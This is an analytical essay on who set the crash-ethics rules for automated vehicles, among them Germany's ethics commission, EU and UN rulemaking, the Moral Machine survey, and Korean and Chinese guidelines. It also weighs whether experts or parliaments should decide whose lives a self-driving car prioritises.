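The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving lists fourteen members. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, and the other members included law professors, philosophers, technology experts and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Two members came from carmakers: Renata Jungo Brüngger, who sat on Daimler's board of management, and Ulrich Eichhorn, Volkswagen's head of research and development. The president of the motoring club ADAC could speak for drivers, and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations could speak for people who buy cars or ride in them. Nobody represented pedestrians or cyclists.

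A working group under Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, dealt with unavoidable harm, which may explain why rule 8 relies heavily on the criminal courts. The full commission met five times at the transport ministry and went on test drives in manufacturers' experimental cars. In January 2017 it heard nine outside experts, none of them from a group for pedestrians, cyclists or crash victims. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and former minister of state, spoke about dilemma situations, and the technical director of the carmakers' association spoke about how people and machines interact.

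Daimler made its claim about German law when the commission had barely begun work, but the timing doesn't prove that Daimler shaped the commission's answer. The commission's report attributes no positions to individual members, so an outsider can't tell who wanted the ban on sacrificing non-involved parties, or who wanted the passage on self-protection that is hard to reconcile with it. The commission asked for more openness from others in its rule 12, which says that guidance on programming the cars should be as transparent as possible and that an independent body should review it.

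### What the legislators had in front of them

The Bundestag passed the bill on automated driving on 20 May 2021. The bill didn't rank occupants against bystanders, so members had no ranking to vote on. They apparently adjusted the balance between the two groups in one place, by adding occupants to the people for whom a faulty vehicle must stop safely.

The sentence comparing the two groups' lives is in the transport ministry's ordinance, which needed the Bundesrat's consent but not a vote in the Bundestag.

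In the EU, the sentence is part of an implementing act, a rule that the European Commission adopts to fill in the details of a law passed by the Parliament and the member states. That law, from 2019, mentions the protection of "vehicle occupants and vulnerable road users" in its title but sets no order of priority between people. Its requirements for automated vehicles concern matters such as data recorders and checks on whether the driver is available.

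National experts vote on the European Commission's draft in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. A draft normally passes if 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, support it. In the 2026 amendment, the Commission recorded the outcome in one line, which states that the measures accord with the committee's opinion. The EU publishes short summaries of such meetings, but they leave out what each government's representative argued. The European Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but it can't amend the text.

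Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the Commission's 2020 expert group (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues) had recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm fell. The Commission didn't make this more ambitious recommendation a requirement, and it didn't explain why.

At the United Nations there is more of a record, and it is mostly congratulation. GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the official reports of the January and March 2026 sessions on the new rules for automated driving. In January, Switzerland asked which approval authorities a certain paragraph applied to. France, the United States, Japan, Norway, Australia and Canada welcomed the drafts, and so did OICA, the international carmakers' association, which can speak at these meetings but has no vote. China thought that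 more work was needed. In March the discussion turned to marker lamps, among other things. These reports contain no exchange about occupants and bystanders, and the nearest thing to one was the proposal in May to count animals as road users. (The reports are summaries, so somebody may have raised the question in a drafting group without leaving a trace.)

France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN, adopted an expert opinion on the ethics of automated vehicles, *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), with the unanimous support of the members present, but the opinion is only advice. Britain's process has been the most public. It consulted on its draft principle on risk to groups of road users, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement.

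### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions made online by people from 233 countries and territories. In each session, a participant saw 13 crashes and chose for each one which of two groups should die. The crashes varied in nine features, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were pedestrians or passengers.

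The researchers then measured how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so in a straight choice between the two, visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. Pedestrians were only about 10 points more likely to survive than passengers, or 55% against 45%. This preference was about equally weak in all three broad clusters of countries the researchers identified. The preference for the young varied much more, and was weakest in a cluster that included Japan and Indonesia.

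The Moral Machine's forty million decisions didn't come from a representative sample, because visitors chose to take part and many were young, educated men. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques raised a deeper objection in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019): players judge one crash at a time, whereas software sets a policy for all of them. Someone who would spare a child over an old person in one pictured crash may not want every car in the country programmed to steer at old people. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat both sides equally, an option the website lacked, and found that people generally wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status.

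The website also made every death certain. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch included the probability of injury in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), where participants programmed their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how much danger each side faced. Participants were also more willing to protect the pedestrians when other drivers did the same, which is mildly encouraging for a law that binds everyone. However, the 2015 surveys had suggested that such a law would put buyers off, and participants in this study were programming imaginary cars they did not have to buy.

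### Majorities that regulators overruled

The table sets the website's results, rounded, beside the rules in Germany and the EU.

| Choice | Preference on the Moral Machine | German and EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| People or animals | People, by almost 60 points | Human life has the highest priority |
| More people or fewer | More, by about 50 points | No express rule |
| Young or old | Young, by about 50 points | No weighing by age |
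| High or low social status | High, by about 35 points | No weighing by personal characteristics |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Legally, by about 35 points | No express rule |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians, by about 10 points | Life outside must not rank below life inside |

The clearest conflict is over age. The German commission reported sixteen months before these results appeared, but the Bundestag and the European Commission kept its ban on distinguishing by age afterwards. Germany's reason is human dignity. In the aircraft case, the Constitutional Court had held that a life has the same protection however little of it is left, which rules out favouring the young because they have more years to lose. Awad and colleagues didn't ask governments to follow the majority, but they warned that any government that gave children no special status would have to explain why, and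 would face a backlash when a car sacrificed a child.

If Bigman and Gray are right, though, the ban on using age may not be so unpopular, because people who favour the young when they have to pick a victim can also prefer a car whose decisions don't depend on age.

The non-subordination rule is close to public opinion on occupants and pedestrians, as the website measured it. A split of 55 to 45 is roughly what to expect if people give both groups similar weight. Nothing in the rule's published history suggests that its drafters consulted such figures, and a survey about buying cars would have supported giving occupants priority.

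The public and official bodies also disagree about how safe self-driving cars should be overall, though this gets much less attention. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four or five times as safe as human drivers, and would broadly accept them at a hundred times as safe. The German commission and Britain's draft both set much lower standards. The overall standard matters on every journey, while the ban on weighing age matters only in a crash where the car could tell the victims apart.

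### Similar wording in Seoul and Beijing

South Korea and China have both issued official ethical guidelines for automated driving, so comparing them is a rough test of how much the procedure affects the result. South Korea's transport ministry published its guidelines on 15 December 2020. *자율주행차 윤리‧보안‧안전 가이드라인 3종 발표* (2020), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes them as advisory. It lists their basic values, which include putting human life before animals and property and minimizing personal and social losses from accidents.

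Much of the Korean draft guideline came from Germany. Hwang, Song and colleagues (2020), who tested the draft on the public in *An Importance Analysis of The Korean Ethical Guideline for Automated Vehicle*, name the German commission's report among their sources, along with three American policy documents. Nearly all of the draft's 22 clauses have a German counterpart, including some of the commission's more unusual ideas, such as an independent public body to study dilemmas and a warning against central control of traffic. But the draft omits the commission's ban on sacrificing non-involved parties, and none of its clauses addresses occupants and bystanders.

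The survey went to 1,200 people's phones over two days in November 2018. Respondents compared the clauses in pairs, and the researchers kept only the responses of the 227 people who answered reasonably consistently. Protecting human life in an unavoidable accident ranked first, with a weight of 0.103, more than twice the average of 0.045. A clause against singling out a specific victim ranked fourth. The clause on a public body for dilemmas ranked twentieth, and Hwang and colleagues suggest this was because respondents saw driving as a private matter in which the state should be careful about interfering.

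The low ranking is partly an effect of how the weights were calculated. Each group of clauses had a fixed total weight, split among its clauses. The regulators' group had 0.132 for six clauses, while the users' group had 0.167 for two, so any clause about regulators was likely to rank near the bottom. The survey is therefore poor evidence that Koreans don't want public bodies involved, though it is decent evidence that they put human life first, which hardly anybody disputes.

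Korea's final guidelines require designers to consider the protection of occupants and the interaction between occupants and things outside the vehicle, according to the Korea Insurance Development Institute (KIDI, 2021). KIDI's list of designers' duties includes reducing the damage from accidents but doesn't mention pedestrians. A later Korean engineering paper, *자율주행자동차 주행안전성 확보를 위한 딜레마 상황 정의 및 운전 전략 도출* (2021), used the guidelines to define dilemma situations but had to take its order of priority from the Road Traffic Act.

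China's science ministry released its guidelines on 23 July 2025. A subcommittee on AI ethics, under the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, organised the drafting. *事关驾驶自动化技术!科技部重磅发布* (Liu, 2025), a Chinese report, appears to follow the official wording closely. Under the guidelines, a system facing an unavoidable accident should show a high respect for life and actively look for ways to minimise harm to people. The basic principles also include fairness and avoiding bias.

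English-language accounts differ on whom the Chinese guidelines protect. Zhang and Woo wrote for Reuters that developers must prioritise "user safety", which suggests the occupants. In China Daily, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) describes a priority for human life that covers people inside and outside the vehicle. Li's version fits the Chinese wording better, since "harm to people" is not limited to users. None of the three reports mentions a rule for cases in which one group can be kept safe only by endangering the other.

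China's authoritarian government arrived at much the same general wording as Germany: life first, as little harm as possible, no unfair discrimination. Democratic procedure therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, reports that China's drafters drew on international standards, which could include principles that began in democracies. South Korea, a democracy, plainly borrowed its draft.

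The procedures were also more alike than the political systems. In both Germany and China, a ministry turned to a group of experts, who wrote principles that few people could object to. China's subcommittee has continued in this way, and according to Gu (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, it published ethical guidelines for intelligent robots on 30 November 2026 for researchers to consult. In Germany, the experts also had to respect the constitutional court's case law, and parliament made some of their principles binding. The non-subordination rule seems to have no counterpart in the Korean or Chinese guidelines, but officials wrote it, so an open vote doesn't explain it either.

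### Whether experts should settle it

The Moral Machine is a good argument against deciding such questions by popular vote. Its visitors favoured executives over homeless people, and a legislature that followed them would have written discrimination against the poor into traffic law. Judges and ethicists are better placed to reject such preferences. But parliaments must also obey constitutions, and the Bundestag itself passed the ban on weighing personal characteristics. Equal worth also doesn't settle how to divide risk between occupants and bystanders. EU law allows a car to give cyclists double weight or to give everyone the same weight, and an expert on human dignity has no special knowledge of which is better.

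Technical bodies can claim special knowledge of other things, such as how hard a bus can brake before its standing passengers fall over, which few members of parliament could say. But the German braking limit for buses with standing passengers is also a judgement about whom to endanger. Koopman and Widen make a similar point about total casualties with a deliberately extreme example, in which road deaths fall by half but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Engineers can measure the fall in deaths, but their expertise doesn't settle whether people should accept it.

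Some technical bodies decline to say whom a self-driving car should protect. ISO's standard *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023) offers guidance on ethical considerations for fully self-driving vehicles, but none on what outcomes their decisions should have. The engineers in Munich and Waterloo likewise left others to set the main weights.

Experts who do answer can disagree. In its *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, the Japanese traffic-safety association IATSS considers a person who suddenly dashes into the road. The car can hit that person, or it can endanger its occupant by swerving into a wall or a bystander by swerving onto the pavement. The association would put the occupant and the bystander first, because neither took the risk. Most visitors to the Moral Machine would probably sympathise, but the EU's non-subordination rule has no exception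 for people who caused the danger. If competent specialists can reach either answer, expertise alone isn't a reason to prefer one.

There is also a legal argument for having parliament decide. German constitutional doctrine reserves essential questions, especially those affecting fundamental rights, for parliament, and EU law has a similar principle. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on intercepting boats at sea borders because the Council had adopted them without the full legislative procedure, even though they involved political choices and interfered with fundamental rights. A rule about whose life a machine may favour looks like a political choice in that sense. The Commission could reply that the non-subordination rule takes no rights away, and that governments that disliked it could have opposed it in the committee. That reply seems sound for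 the current rule, but it would be much weaker for one that required occupants to accept extra risk.

People who want an open decision also have to say how it would work. The Chinese philosophers Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, want the government to impose one ethical setting on all cars, and expect broad and thorough discussion to resolve disputes over its content. That is optimistic, given that the German commission's fourteen members couldn't agree on counting lives after nine months. *Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving*, another Chinese article, treats putting these cars on public roads as an experiment on society and argues for involving the groups affected. This is a more modest aim, since people can be heard without everyone agreeing.

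Britain has come closest to doing this. Organisations sent most of the responses to its 2025 call for evidence, and carmakers can afford to answer every consultation. But the Law Commissions had already heard from pedestrians, cyclists and other groups, and the government's draft now limits the risk to each group, though the word "disproportionate" weakens the limit. Anyone who objects to that word can complain to a member of parliament before the vote. The EU adopted nothing similar, and its only explanation is a one-line reference to a committee's opinion.
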